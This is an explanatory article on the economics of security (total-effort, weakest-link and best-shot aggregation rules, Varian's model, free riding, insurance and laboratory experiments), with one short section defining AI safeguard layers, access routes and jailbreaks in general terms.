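# Weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort models of security, and how they apply to AI safeguards

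## Three ways that separate efforts combine into one level of security

Total-effort, weakest-link and best-shot models are economic models of how the separate efforts of many people or components combine into one level of security. That level depends on the sum of the efforts in the total-effort model, on the smallest effort in the weakest-link model, and on the largest in the best-shot model. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link and best-shot models in a 1983 article on goods that a whole community shares. Hal Varian, also an economist, later applied all three models to the reliability and security of computer systems.

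Suppose a firm with ten offices has a thousand hours to spend on security. If the offices' efforts add up, an hour is worth the same at any office. If an intruder who gets into one office can reach all the others, only the hours spent at the worst-defended office help. If a single alert team can spot an intruder anywhere in the firm, security depends only on the best of the ten offices' teams. The way efforts combine also affects how much each office will do if left to decide for itself, because an office that can rely on the work of others has less reason to do its own. Economists came to the subject through this question of incentives, as part of the theory of public goods.

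### Public goods and free riding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, and that nobody can keep others from using. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her walking there does not dim it. National defence is the standard large example. Citizens may want quite different amounts of defence, but they all get the same amount.

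Whether something is a public good can change. Radio broadcasts were public goods until digital technology made it practical to exclude listeners who had not paid. Security is also a public good in some cases and not in others. A lock on a bedroom door mainly protects the person who fitted it, while a well-maintained server protects everyone whose files are on it. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian considers the second kind of case. The reliability of a computer system often depends on many programmers and administrators, which makes it a public good for all its users.

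Free riding means making little or no effort because the efforts of others already protect you, as Sally does when she benefits from the streetlight but leaves Bob to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a numerical example. A radio station costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If Sally contributes, Bob gains 25 by splitting the cost with her and 100 by letting her pay all of it. If she doesn't contribute, he loses 50 by paying for the station alone and gets zero by not paying, since the station isn't built. Bob does better by not paying in both cases, and so does Sally, because her payoffs are the same.

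A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own choice. Here, the equilibrium is that neither person pays and the station isn't built, even though both would prefer to share the cost. The social optimum is the set of efforts that maximises everyone's total benefits minus their total costs. Here that means building the station, which is worth 200 to the two of them together and costs 150, a net gain of 50 however they divide the bill.

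### Hirshleifer's departure from the sum

The radio station goes on air once the total contributions cover its cost, and a unit of money from Bob counts as much as a unit from Sally. Before 1983, economists generally assumed that public goods work this way, with the amount available to a community being the total of what its members provide. The assumption is fair for some goods. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond uses the example of greenhouse gases, where every country's cuts count towards the result, but one country's cuts are not enough if the others keep polluting.

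Hirshleifer argued that the sum is only one of many possibilities, and that some of the others matter in practice. He used the term "social composition function" for any function that turns individual contributions into the amount that everyone gets. Sandler (2006), who reviewed its uses in the study of alliances, counter-terrorism and weapons proliferation, also calls it an aggregation technology. A shorter name is "aggregation rule". Let xᵢ be the effort of person i, and X the level of the resulting good. The table applies the three rules to three people whose efforts are 2, 5 and 9.

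| Aggregation rule | Formula | Level X | X if the lowest effort rises by 1 | X if the highest effort rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = sum of xᵢ | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | X = min xᵢ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max xᵢ | 9 | 9 | 10 |

One more unit of effort from the person in the middle, whose effort is 5, would raise security only under total effort. Hirshleifer (1985) uses the same notation for the weakest-link rule in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short note that corrects a misdrawn diagram of that case in the original article.

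His example of the weakest link is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each citizen decides privately how high a dike to build along their own stretch of coast, and once the sea tops the lowest dike, it floods the whole island. A citizen who builds a three-metre dike next to a neighbour's one-metre dike has only one metre of protection, and the other two metres are wasted. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, works through a version with two inhabitants before disputing whether the island is a good example. The more nervous inhabitant wants a high dike but learns that the other plans a low one, and so builds only to the lower height.

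Free riding works differently on such an island. Brooks reproduces a game from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer in which each of two players can contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. If both contribute, each ends up with 1. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gets 0. If neither does, both get 0. Bob did best by keeping his money when Sally contributed, but in the dike game a player does best by contributing when the other does, because holding back destroys their own benefit as well as the other's.

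The outcome in which both contribute is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is also the social optimum. But the outcome in which neither contributes is an equilibrium too, since neither player gains by building half a dike alone. In a third equilibrium, each player contributes with a probability of one half. The textbook suggests that sensible players will settle on contributing. That is plausible when they can see that both would be better off, but it is an assumption about what people expect of one another and does not follow from the definition of an equilibrium.

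Hirshleifer expected to find the weakest-link rule in what he called linear situations, where every individual has a veto over the total. Examples are a chain bridge where each member of the community looks after one link, a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship, and an orchestra that one bad player can spoil. He also thought that disasters come close to this rule, because a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty, and he used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in them. But a flood or an earthquake also changes other things, including how people feel about their neighbours, so the weakest-link rule may not fully explain their behaviour.

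The best-shot rule was his opposite case. It tends to arise when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community that any one person's effort might secure. Once someone secures it, everyone benefits, and the lesser efforts have added nothing. The Richmond Fed's example is defence against an asteroid, where one successful interception protects every country, including those that never built a rocket. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected on theoretical grounds that free riding would be greatest under this rule and least under the weakest link.

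### Varian's city

Varian restates the rules with a city under attack. In the total-effort version, one wall defends the city, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. In the weakest-link version, the wall varies in height, and the chance of holding out depends on its lowest point. In the best-shot version, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters. The purpose, the builders and the enemy can all stay the same across the three versions, while the rule changes with the layout of the walls and how the work on them fits together.

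Varian also separates how efforts combine from how the combined effort affects the chance of success. In his model, two parties exert efforts x₁ and x₂. The aggregation rule, F, turns these into one number, which is either their sum, the smaller of the two or the larger. A second function, P, turns that number into the probability that the system works. Varian assumes that P rises as F rises, but by less and less, so the first hours of work add more safety than later ones. Doubling F therefore does not generally double that probability.

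Each party i gains a value vᵢ if the system works and pays a cost cᵢ for every unit of effort. The expected payoff to party i is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

and the payoff to the two of them together is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · (v₁ + v₂) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂.

These two expressions make the earlier definitions exact. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of efforts at which neither party can raise its own payoff by changing only its own effort. The social optimum is the pair that maximises the joint payoff. The two can differ because the first party, in deciding whether to work another hour, counts v₁ and ignores v₂, although the hour may protect both. Since only F changes from one version of the model to the next, any difference in predicted behaviour must come from the rule for combining efforts. Under total effort, one party typically does all the work, while under the weakest link each does no more than match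 the other.

### Whose efforts, and which outcome

Varian remarks that many systems mix the three cases. Suppose a city has an outer and an inner wall, each wall has two stretches, and a separate gang of masons builds each stretch. The height of a stretch depends on the sum of its gang's efforts (total effort). Each wall protects only as well as its lower stretch (weakest link), and the city is as safe as its better wall makes it (best shot), because an enemy must get over both. If the stretches of the outer wall stand at 7 and 4, and those of the inner wall at 6 and 5, the outer wall gives a protection of 4 and the inner wall 5, so the city's protection is 5. One more unit of work on the lower stretch of the inner wall raises this to 6, while the same unit anywhere else changes nothing.

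The three rules apply at different levels of the city's defenses, so no single rule describes the whole city. The masons in one gang follow total effort, the gangs that share a wall follow the weakest link, and the two walls follow best shot. A rule describes how a specified set of contributors produces a specified outcome, so it can change when the contributors or the outcome changes.

Which model applies depends partly on whether the defender's or the attacker's success is being considered. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), on contests in which two opponents divide their resources among several battlefields, treats the same contest as weakest link for the defender and best shot for the attacker. The defender has to hold every vulnerable point, while the attacker needs to break through at only one. The Irish Republican Army described the attacker's position with the words "We only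 have to be lucky once" in its statement after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher.

Which side follows which rule can reverse when the outcome changes. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) describes intelligence agencies that try to stop terrorists as following the best-shot rule, because only one agency needs to uncover the plot, and the terrorist organisation as following the weakest-link rule. The paper is concerned with detection, and a group that wants to stay hidden must conceal all of its plots. The IRA's boast was about a successful strike, for which one plot is enough, so both descriptions can be true of the same organisation at the same time. Anyone who calls security "a weakest-link problem" therefore needs to specify whose efforts they mean and what those efforts are supposed to achieve.

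### The vocabulary of AI safeguards

The same two details matter for artificial intelligence. Companies that release AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and often add further checks. A safeguard layer is a check that a request to a model, or the model's answer, must pass. For example, one program may screen the request, the model may decline it, and another program may screen the answer. A route is a way to reach the model's capability, such as a chat interface or a programming interface through which other software sends requests. Each route has its own layers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

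This raises two questions. How do the layers and routes around a single model combine into one level of protection? And how do the efforts of different parties combine when many attackers probe the same released models and developers protect their models unequally?

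## Who makes the effort under each rule

Getting predictions from Varian's model requires numbers for the values, the costs and the function P. Suppose two firms share a server that, when working, is worth 10 to Firm 1 and 5 to Firm 2. Each unit of effort has a cost of 1 to the firm that makes it, and the probability that the server works is P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), where F is the firms' combined effort. With no effort, the server always fails. One unit gives it a 63 per cent chance of working, two units 86 per cent and three units 95 per cent, so each unit adds less than the one before. Both firms know all these numbers.

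Varian starts from what a firm would do if it had the system to itself. It would go on adding effort as long as the extra chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth to it, exceeded the cost. It would stop where

vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ.

Here P′ is the slope of P, the extra probability per unit of further effort, and it equals e^(−x) in the example. Solving for x gives a stand-alone effort of ln(vᵢ/cᵢ), the logarithm of the firm's benefit-cost ratio. Firm 1 has a ratio of 10, so it would supply ln 10, or about 2.30, making the server 90 per cent reliable. Firm 2 has a ratio of 5, so it would supply ln 5, or about 1.61, making the server 80 per cent reliable. The predictions for all three rules follow from these two stand-alone efforts.

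### Total effort

Under total effort, Firm 1 wants the combined effort to reach ln 10 and does not care who supplies it. Its best response, meaning the effort that gives it the highest payoff for a given effort by Firm 2, is therefore to make up the difference:

x₁ = max(ln 10 − x₂, 0), and in the same way x₂ = max(ln 5 − x₁, 0).

Both conditions hold only when Firm 1 supplies ln 10 and Firm 2 supplies nothing. At ln 10, further effort is worth 0.5 per unit to Firm 2 but costs 1, so Firm 2 adds none. If Firm 2 worked alone, it would stop at ln 5, where further effort is still worth 2 per unit to Firm 1, so Firm 1 would add to it. If both firms worked, their combined effort would have to equal ln 10 and ln 5 at once.

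Varian concludes that under total effort, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines reliability and everyone else free rides. Firm 1 ends up with 9 − 2.30 = 6.70, and Firm 2 gets 4.50 without doing any work. If the server became worth 6 or even 9 to Firm 2, neither firm's effort would change. The firms can share the work only when their ratios are exactly equal, and then any division of the same total effort is an equilibrium.

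The social optimum counts the benefits to both firms, which total 15, so effort should continue until 15e^(−F) = 1. This gives F = ln 15, or about 2.71, and a reliability of 93.3 per cent. Firm 1 stops short of this because it ignores the 5 that a working server is worth to Firm 2. The loss is small, with a joint payoff of 11.20 in equilibrium and 11.29 at the optimum, so free riding here affects who makes the effort much more than how secure the server is.

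The wrong firm can also end up doing the work in equilibrium. The work falls to the firm with the higher ratio of value to cost, but at the optimum it would fall to the firm with the lower cost, because a unit of effort protects both firms equally whoever makes it. Suppose that Firm 2 has better engineers and its cost per unit falls to 0.8. Its ratio rises to 6.25, still below Firm 1's 10, so Firm 1 continues to do all the work at a cost of 1 per unit. At the optimum, Firm 2 would do all the work and raise reliability to 94.7 per cent.

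This all-or-nothing division depends on Varian's assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. If each extra hour costs a firm more than the last, say because of overtime pay, both firms will contribute. For example, if the cost is half the square of a firm's effort, Firm 1 supplies 1.34 and Firm 2 supplies 0.67, in proportion to what the server is worth to them. Firm 2 still does less than it would alone. The prediction that one party makes all the effort is therefore more fragile than the prediction that parties rely on each other's effort.

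### Weakest link

If the server is only as safe as the less careful firm makes it, effort beyond the other firm's level is wasted. Each firm matches the other up to its own stand-alone effort and goes no further:

x₁ = min(x₂, ln 10) and x₂ = min(x₁, ln 5).

Any common effort between zero and ln 5 satisfies both conditions. Suppose each firm supplies 1 unit. A firm that did more would spend more and gain nothing. If Firm 2 did slightly less, it would save 1 per unit of effort but lose 1.84 per unit in expected value, and Firm 1 would lose 3.68. Neither firm gains by changing its effort alone, although both would gain by raising their effort together.

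The equilibria therefore range from a server that always fails to one that works 80 per cent of the time. Both firms prefer the highest equilibrium, which gives 6.39 to Firm 1 and 2.39 to Firm 2, so Varian considers it the natural one to expect. But a firm that supplies ln 5 while the other supplies nothing loses 1.61, so each has to be fairly confident that the other will match its effort, as in the dike game.

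Even the best equilibrium falls short of the social optimum. Raising the lower effort by one unit now takes a unit from each firm, at a total cost of 2, so the optimum is where 15e^(−x) = 2. Each firm should therefore supply ln 7.5, or about 2.01, which gives a reliability of 86.7 per cent. But at that level Firm 2's last unit of effort costs it 1 and returns only 0.67, so it would cut back to ln 5, and Firm 1 would follow. If the two firms had the same benefit-cost ratio, neither would cut back first, and the best equilibrium would be the optimum.

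Moving from the best equilibrium to the optimum would raise Firm 1's payoff by 0.26 and lower Firm 2's by 0.07. Firm 1 could therefore pay Firm 2 between 0.07 and 0.26 to work harder, and both would gain. Under total effort, money spent on encouraging Firm 2 has no effect until Firm 2's ratio passes Firm 1's. Under the weakest link, raising the server's value to Firm 2 from 5 to 6 lifts reliability in the best equilibrium from 80 to 83 per cent, while doubling its value to Firm 1 has no effect.

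The weakest-link optimum, at 86.7 per cent, is also below the total-effort optimum of 93.3 per cent. Varian shows that this holds for any values and costs in his model. Under total effort, the party with the lowest cost can supply each extra unit of security alone, whereas under the weakest link everyone must contribute. A less reliable system may therefore be the right choice under the weakest link, so low reliability alone is not evidence that anyone has shirked.

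### Best shot and the second equilibrium

The workshop version of the paper that Varian published as a book chapter in 2004 covers the equilibria under best shot in only two sentences. It describes the case as "equivalent to the linear case", meaning total effort, and adds that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio will obviously be the only one to contribute. The first half of that is true of the optimum. Since only the larger effort counts, one firm should do all the work, and with a combined value of 15 it should supply ln 15, as under total effort. (With equal costs, the firms could also split ln 15 between them under total effort. Under best shot, splitting it would waste the smaller share.)

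The remark is wrong because there is more than one equilibrium. In one, Firm 1 supplies ln 10 and Firm 2 free rides, as Varian describes. In another, Firm 2 supplies ln 5 and Firm 1 supplies nothing, even though it values the server twice as highly.

To see why, suppose that Firm 2 is already supplying ln 5, so that the server works 80 per cent of the time and is worth 8 to Firm 1. Firm 1 would like 90 per cent, which would be worth 9. Under total effort, it could reach that level by adding ln 2, or 0.69, to Firm 2's effort, which is worthwhile for a gain of 1. Under best shot, Firm 2's effort doesn't count towards the higher level. Firm 1 would have to supply the full 2.30 itself for the same gain, so it prefers to stay idle. Firm 2 knows that the server will fail without its effort, so it supplies as much as it would alone.

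Under the best-shot rule, each firm's best response jumps at a threshold instead of changing gradually as it does under total effort. Firm 1 supplies ln 10 if Firm 2's effort is below about 1.11, and nothing if it is above. Firm 2 supplies ln 5 if Firm 1's effort is below 0.65, and nothing if it is above. Neither firm adds a small effort to the other's, because it would have no effect.

Jhih-Hua Jhang-Li's 2006 lecture slides on Varian's paper include this second equilibrium and state when it exists. Writing x̄₁ and x̄₂ for the stand-alone efforts, and letting Firm 1 be the one with the higher ratio, the condition is

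v₁P(x̄₂) ≥ v₁P(x̄₁) − c₁x̄₁.

The second equilibrium requires Firm 1 to do at least as well from the reliability Firm 2 would provide for free as from buying its own. In the example, Firm 1 gets 8 by relying on Firm 2 and 6.70 by buying its own, after paying for it. With Firm 1's value at 10, this equilibrium disappears once the server is worth less than about 3.03 to Firm 2, because Firm 2 would then provide too little protection for Firm 1 to rely on. Varian's remark therefore holds only when one party has far more at stake than the other.

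The payoffs under the three rules are as follows.

| Rule and outcome | Effort of Firm 1 | Effort of Firm 2 | Reliability | Payoff to Firm 1 | Payoff to Firm 2 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, equilibrium | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 6.70 | 4.50 | 11.20 |
| Total effort, optimum | 2.71 between them | | 93.3% | depends on the split | depends on the split | 11.29 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.61 | 1.61 | 80% | 6.39 | 2.39 | 8.78 |
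| Weakest link, optimum | 2.01 | 2.01 | 86.7% | 6.65 | 2.32 | 8.97 |
| Best shot, Firm 1 works | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 6.70 | 4.50 | 11.20 |
| Best shot, Firm 2 works | 0 | 1.61 | 80% | 8.00 | 2.39 | 10.39 |
| Best shot, optimum | 2.71 by either firm | 0 for the other | 93.3% | depends on who works | depends on who works | 11.29 |

The weakest-link and best-shot rules both leave the firms with several equilibria. Under weakest link, the firms agree on which equilibrium is best and need only trust each other to reach it. Under best shot they disagree, because each prefers the equilibrium in which the other protects the server. If each expects the other to protect it, neither does. That outcome is not an equilibrium, because each firm would regret its choice on learning what the other had done, but two firms that choose once and at the same time could easily end up there.

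Game theorists deal with such situations by letting players choose at random. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"*, find that any number of players in a group of identical players may be active in equilibrium, and that the active ones all choose their efforts at random in the same way. Suppose the server is worth 10 to each firm. In the equilibrium where both are active, each does nothing with probability one tenth and otherwise picks an effort between 0 and ln 10. On average, they spend 2.81 between them and get a reliability of 81 per cent. A firm working alone would have spent 2.30 and got 90 per cent. The extra money goes on duplicated work, and the firms still risk both doing little.

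### What changes when one firm moves first

So far, each firm has chosen its effort without seeing the other's. In practice, one often acts first, as when a company releases software with known weaknesses and its customers then decide how much to spend on protecting themselves. Varian considers a version in which the second party sees the first party's effort before choosing its own.

Under total effort, having one firm move first can only leave security the same or make it worse. If Firm 2 moves first, it does nothing, Firm 1 supplies ln 10, and reliability is 90 per cent as before. If Firm 1 moves first and does nothing, Firm 2 faces an unprotected server and supplies ln 5. Firm 1 gets 8 this way, compared with 6.70 from doing the work itself, so it chooses this and reliability falls to 80 per cent. A small contribution from Firm 1 would be pointless, because Firm 2 would reduce its effort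 by the same amount.

When the firms chose simultaneously, Firm 1 could not leave the effort to Firm 2. Had Firm 2 supplied ln 5, Firm 1 would have wanted to add to it, and Firm 2 would have known that. Moving first helps Firm 1 by committing it to doing nothing, so the result holds only if that commitment is binding. If Firm 1 can add the missing effort later, as a firm that maintains a server usually can, Firm 2 has reason to wait for it to do so.

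The party with more at stake will not always hold back. Firm 1 compares the free protection it would get from Firm 2 with the protection it could buy for itself, the same comparison that decides whether best shot has a second equilibrium. If the server is worth less than about 3.03 to Firm 2, Firm 1 does the work even when it moves first. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) gives an example in which the benefit grows with the logarithm of the total contribution. In that example, the party that values the good more contributes only if the other values it less than about 37 per cent as much. For the two firms the figure is 30 per cent, so the exact threshold depends on the shape of the benefits, though the general pattern holds regardless.

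Anyone who can set the order of moves should therefore have the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. An auction for the first move would produce the same order without anyone having to set it. Firm 1 gains 1.30 by moving first instead of second, but Firm 2 gains 2.11, because it would be free riding on a firm that provides more. Firm 2 would therefore outbid Firm 1. Varian shows that the party that values the good less always wins such an auction when the two parties' tastes are close enough for the order to matter.

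He also shows that two parties could reach the optimum if each first offered to pay a share of the other's costs, and both then chose their efforts. In the example, Firm 1 would offer to pay two thirds of Firm 2's costs, and Firm 2 one third of Firm 1's. Firm 1 then pays 0.67 for each unit of effort and Firm 2 pays 0.33, whichever firm makes it, so both want a total of ln 15. But Firm 2 ends up with 3.76, less than the 4.50 it got by free riding, so it would prefer not to have the scheme. The firms would also need to verify each other's effort, which is hard when the effort consists of careful programming.

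Moving in turn works differently under the weakest link. If Firm 1 goes first, it supplies ln 5, because it knows that Firm 2 will match it up to that level and no further. If Firm 2 goes first, it also supplies ln 5, since Firm 1 will match that. Either order leads to the best of the simultaneous equilibria and eliminates the others, because the first firm no longer has to guess what the second will do. Varian notes that Hirshleifer used this argument to defend the best equilibrium as the reasonable outcome. Moving in turn still does not get the firms to ln 7.5, because Firm 2's interest in the server is too limited for it to supply more than ln 5.

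Under best shot, Varian's comparison with total effort holds up better when the firms choose in turn than when they choose simultaneously. Whichever firm moves first does nothing and the other does all the work, so reliability is 90 per cent if Firm 2 goes first and 80 per cent if Firm 1 does. Unlike under total effort, both outcomes were already equilibria when the firms chose simultaneously. Moving in turn determines which one occurs and rules out the case in which each firm waits for the other.

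### How people play these games

Experiments give some support to the predictions about order. Harrison and Hirshleifer found that subjects who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules. When subjects chose without seeing each other's choices, they only partly achieved the theoretical ideal.

*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) reports a closer test of the total-effort version, with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student had 17 tokens to divide between a private account and an account shared with one other student. One member of each pair got higher returns from the shared account than their partner did. The students played 15 rounds, changing partners so that they could not build up a reputation, and were paid in cash for one round chosen at random.

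The theory predicted that the pair would contribute 15 tokens if they chose simultaneously, all from the high-return player. If that player moved first, the total should fall to 6, all from the low-return player. The actual averages were 14.3 and 10.2. When the low-return player moved first, the average was 13.3, not significantly different from the simultaneous average. Security in Varian's sense would have been lowest when the high-return player moved first, the order he warned against, but the drop was less than half the size he predicted.

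His prediction about who does the work was much less accurate. Only 4 per cent of the simultaneous games ended with one player giving 15 tokens and the other none. On average, the high-return players gave 10.5 tokens and the low-return players gave 3.8. In the sequential games, many second movers refused to make up for a partner who had given little or nothing. When the low-return player went first, the second mover gave less than would have maximised their own earnings in 49 per cent of the games, and this became more common with experience. First movers who expected to profit from holding back generally did not profit from it.

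Free riding went much more smoothly when the second mover did it. In another set of games, Gächter and colleagues lowered the low-return player's returns further, so that the high-return player was predicted to give 15 tokens even when moving first. High-return players gave roughly that much. The second movers seldom gave anything to share the burden or reward a partner who had already done the work, though the students would pay to punish a partner who had left the work to them.

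Andreoni and colleagues ran an earlier experiment that included a best-shot game, in which play settled on the predicted outcome. Gächter and colleagues compare that experiment with their own. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the result to the payoffs. Under total effort, a second player who feels guilty about free riding can take over some of the work. Under best shot, adding a small contribution to a large one helps nobody, so players cannot make the outcome fairer while also making the person who did the work better off.

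## What happens as more people share the work

The predictions so far are for two parties, but a real system may depend on hundreds of people. Varian extends his model to larger groups, first with parties whose costs differ and then with identical parties.

Suppose a working server is worth 10 to every firm that uses it, and each firm's cost per unit of effort is a random number between 1 and 5. The probability that the server works is still 1 − e^(−F). A firm with cost c, acting alone, would work until the chance of failure fell to c/10. Under total effort, the firm with the lowest cost does all the work. Under the weakest link, the firm with the highest cost sets the level for everyone, assuming that the firms reach their best equilibrium. As the group grows, its lowest cost tends to fall and its highest cost tends to rise, so reliability rises under total effort and falls under the weakest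 link.

| Number of firms | Total effort, equilibrium | Total effort, optimum | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 88% | 63% | 70% |
| 10 | 86% | 99% | 54% | 70% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% | 50% | 70% |

The weakest-link optimum depends on the average cost, which does not tend to rise or fall as the group grows. The gap below it widens because the firm with the highest cost counts only its own benefit when deciding how hard to work. In this example the decline stops at 50 per cent because no firm's cost is above 5. If costs could exceed 10, a large enough group would almost certainly include a firm with such a cost, and that firm would do nothing, so the server would always fail.

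This decline does not occur when the firms are identical. If every firm has a value of 10 and a cost of 1, the best weakest-link equilibrium is 90 per cent reliability for any number of firms. The optimum is also 90 per cent, because each extra firm raises total benefit and total cost in the same proportion. Under total effort, reliability stays at 90 per cent too, since the firms still stop at a combined effort of ln 10. But more firms now benefit from each unit of effort, so the optimum rises from 95 per cent with two firms to 99 per cent with ten. Free riding reduces the average payoff per firm by 0.15 in a group of two, 0.67 in a group of ten and 0.94 in a group of a hundred. The loss in the two-firm example was therefore small partly because there were only two firms.

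### Adding insurance

Varian's firms can only try to prevent a failure. Computer users can also limit the damage, for example by keeping backups. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, add this option to a model with N players, who all have the same costs and choose at the same time. The payoff to player i is

Uᵢ = M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − beᵢ − csᵢ.

Each player starts with an amount M. An attack comes with probability p, and a successful attack costs a player L. Each player chooses a level of protection eᵢ and a level of insurance sᵢ, both between 0 and 1. Insurance means backups and similar precautions, which help only the player who pays for them. Full protection costs b and full insurance costs c (in Varian's model, c was the cost of effort). H is the probability that the group's joint protection blocks an attack. It equals the average of the players' protection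 levels under total effort, the lowest level under weakest link and the highest under best shot.

A player with no protection or insurance loses pL on average. Suppose there are ten players, pL = 5, full protection costs b = 1 and insurance costs c = 3. If everyone protects fully, each pays 1 and no attack succeeds, which is better for all of them than paying 3 for insurance or losing 5.

Under total effort, however, no one protects. A player who goes from no protection to full protection raises the average by a tenth. This saves that player 0.5 and costs 1. Protecting is worthwhile only if pL/N exceeds b, or

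pL > bN,

which fails here for any group of more than five. All ten players insure instead and pay 3 each for safety that they could have had for 1. If insurance cost more than 5, they would do nothing and lose 5 each on average.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee protection either. In a group of four, protecting costs a player 1 and saves 1.25, so everyone protecting is an equilibrium. But if the other three only insure, a lone protector pays 1 and still expects to lose 3.75, and would rather insure too. Grossklags and colleagues show that protection is the only equilibrium when insurance costs more than b + pL(N − 1)/N, which is 4.75 here.

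Varian's model has the same total-effort rule, but the server's security doesn't fall as the group grows, because the model adds up members' efforts, whereas the model with insurance averages them. In Varian's model, new firms help guard the same server, so ten hours of work protect it equally well whether the group has two members or a hundred. In the model with insurance, the same ten hours add less security in a larger group, as they would if every new member brought another machine to defend. Whether security falls as a total-effort group grows therefore depends on whether new members add only labour or also add to what needs protecting.

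### The weakest link and the problem of trust

Under the weakest link, the players protect at a common level e or not at all. At level e, each expects to lose 5(1 − e) to attacks and pays e for protection. This is better than paying 3 for insurance if e is above one half. The general condition is

e > (pL − c)/(pL − b)

when insurance costs less than the expected loss. The number of players doesn't appear in it, so a hundred players can sustain full protection as an equilibrium just as two can.

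Relying on everyone becomes riskier as the group grows. If each of 100 players has a 1 per cent chance of failing to protect, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. (If a common cause makes players fail together, the chance is lower.) A player who protects fully pays 1 and expects to lose another 5 if anyone else does nothing, whereas insurance costs 3 whatever the others do. Protecting is therefore the better choice only if the chance that someone else fails is below 40 per cent. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of failing, this is true only in groups of up to 51. In a larger group, a player will choose insurance even though each of the others is 99 per cent likely to protect.

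Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group, the slightest rumour of one defection can make protection collapse. This is compatible with Varian's result that identical parties can reach the optimum at any group size, because Varian identifies the best equilibrium, while the rumour affects whether players trust each other enough to risk aiming for it.

The best-known laboratory evidence on this point comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, who published it in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the experiments in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and then learned the lowest effort in the group. In each round a student earned

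$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and all the students were best off when everyone chose 7.

By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students had dropped to the lowest effort, 1. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, and by the fifth round 96 per cent of the students were choosing 7. When the cost returned, 84 per cent dropped to 1 within five rounds. The students probably understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when effort was free, but playing 7 together did not give them enough confidence to keep choosing it.

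Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. If the choice is only between 1 and 7, a student should choose 7 when the chance that everyone else will do so is above one half. A student in a pair therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of one partner, while a student in a group of 15 needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14.

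Small groups seem to have helped most when their members could get used to each other, since efforts drifted without a clear trend when the students changed partners every round. The payoff rule also mattered. In a related set of experiments, members of nine-person groups earned more when the group's median effort was higher, and less the further their own effort was from it. One careless member can pull down a minimum but barely affects a median. These groups settled at or near their first-round median rather than falling to the lowest effort level.

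Behaviour was less orderly in a pilot study that resembled computer security more closely. In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) had students at Berkeley set their protection and insurance with two sliders for 150 rounds of five seconds each. Attacks occurred in about a third of the rounds. The students didn't know how many others were in their group, what the others chose or that the lowest level of protection would decide the result. The pilot had only three games, two with two players and one with three.

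None of the games settled into a predicted equilibrium. In one pair, both players chose high protection but kept buying a lot of insurance, even though few attacks succeeded after round 50. In the group of three, two players relied mostly on insurance, while the third never adapted to the low protection that at least one of the others had chosen.

The pilot had seven players, so it cannot show an effect of group size. Its prices also gave the players little reason to protect. Protection and insurance cost the same, so the threshold (pL − c)/(pL − b) was 1, and protection could be stable only if everyone protected fully. Even then, protection would have saved them nothing over insurance, which carried no risk from the other players' choices. The pilot is better evidence that people struggle to find a sensible policy when they don't know which rule applies, and computer users often don't know.

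### When one protector is enough

Grossklags and colleagues claim that no equilibrium with protection exists under the best-shot rule. They argue that once one player protects, all the others want to free ride, and if everyone free rides, every player wants to protect. The players would therefore switch back and forth forever.

This is true only if all the players have to make the same choice. As with the two firms that shared a server, one player can protect everyone while the others free ride. In the group of ten, with pL = 5, b = 1 and c = 3 as before, the protector pays 1, which is less than the 3 for insurance or the expected loss of 5, and the other nine are safe without paying. Whenever protection costs less than both insurance and the expected loss, there are N Nash equilibria of this kind, one for each possible protector. The back-and-forth arises if all the players react at once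 to what the others did last time.

Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta reach a similar conclusion in *Top guns may not fire* (2013) about contests between groups where only each group's highest effort counts. In equilibrium, at most one member of each group makes any effort, and that member may not be the one with the most to gain.

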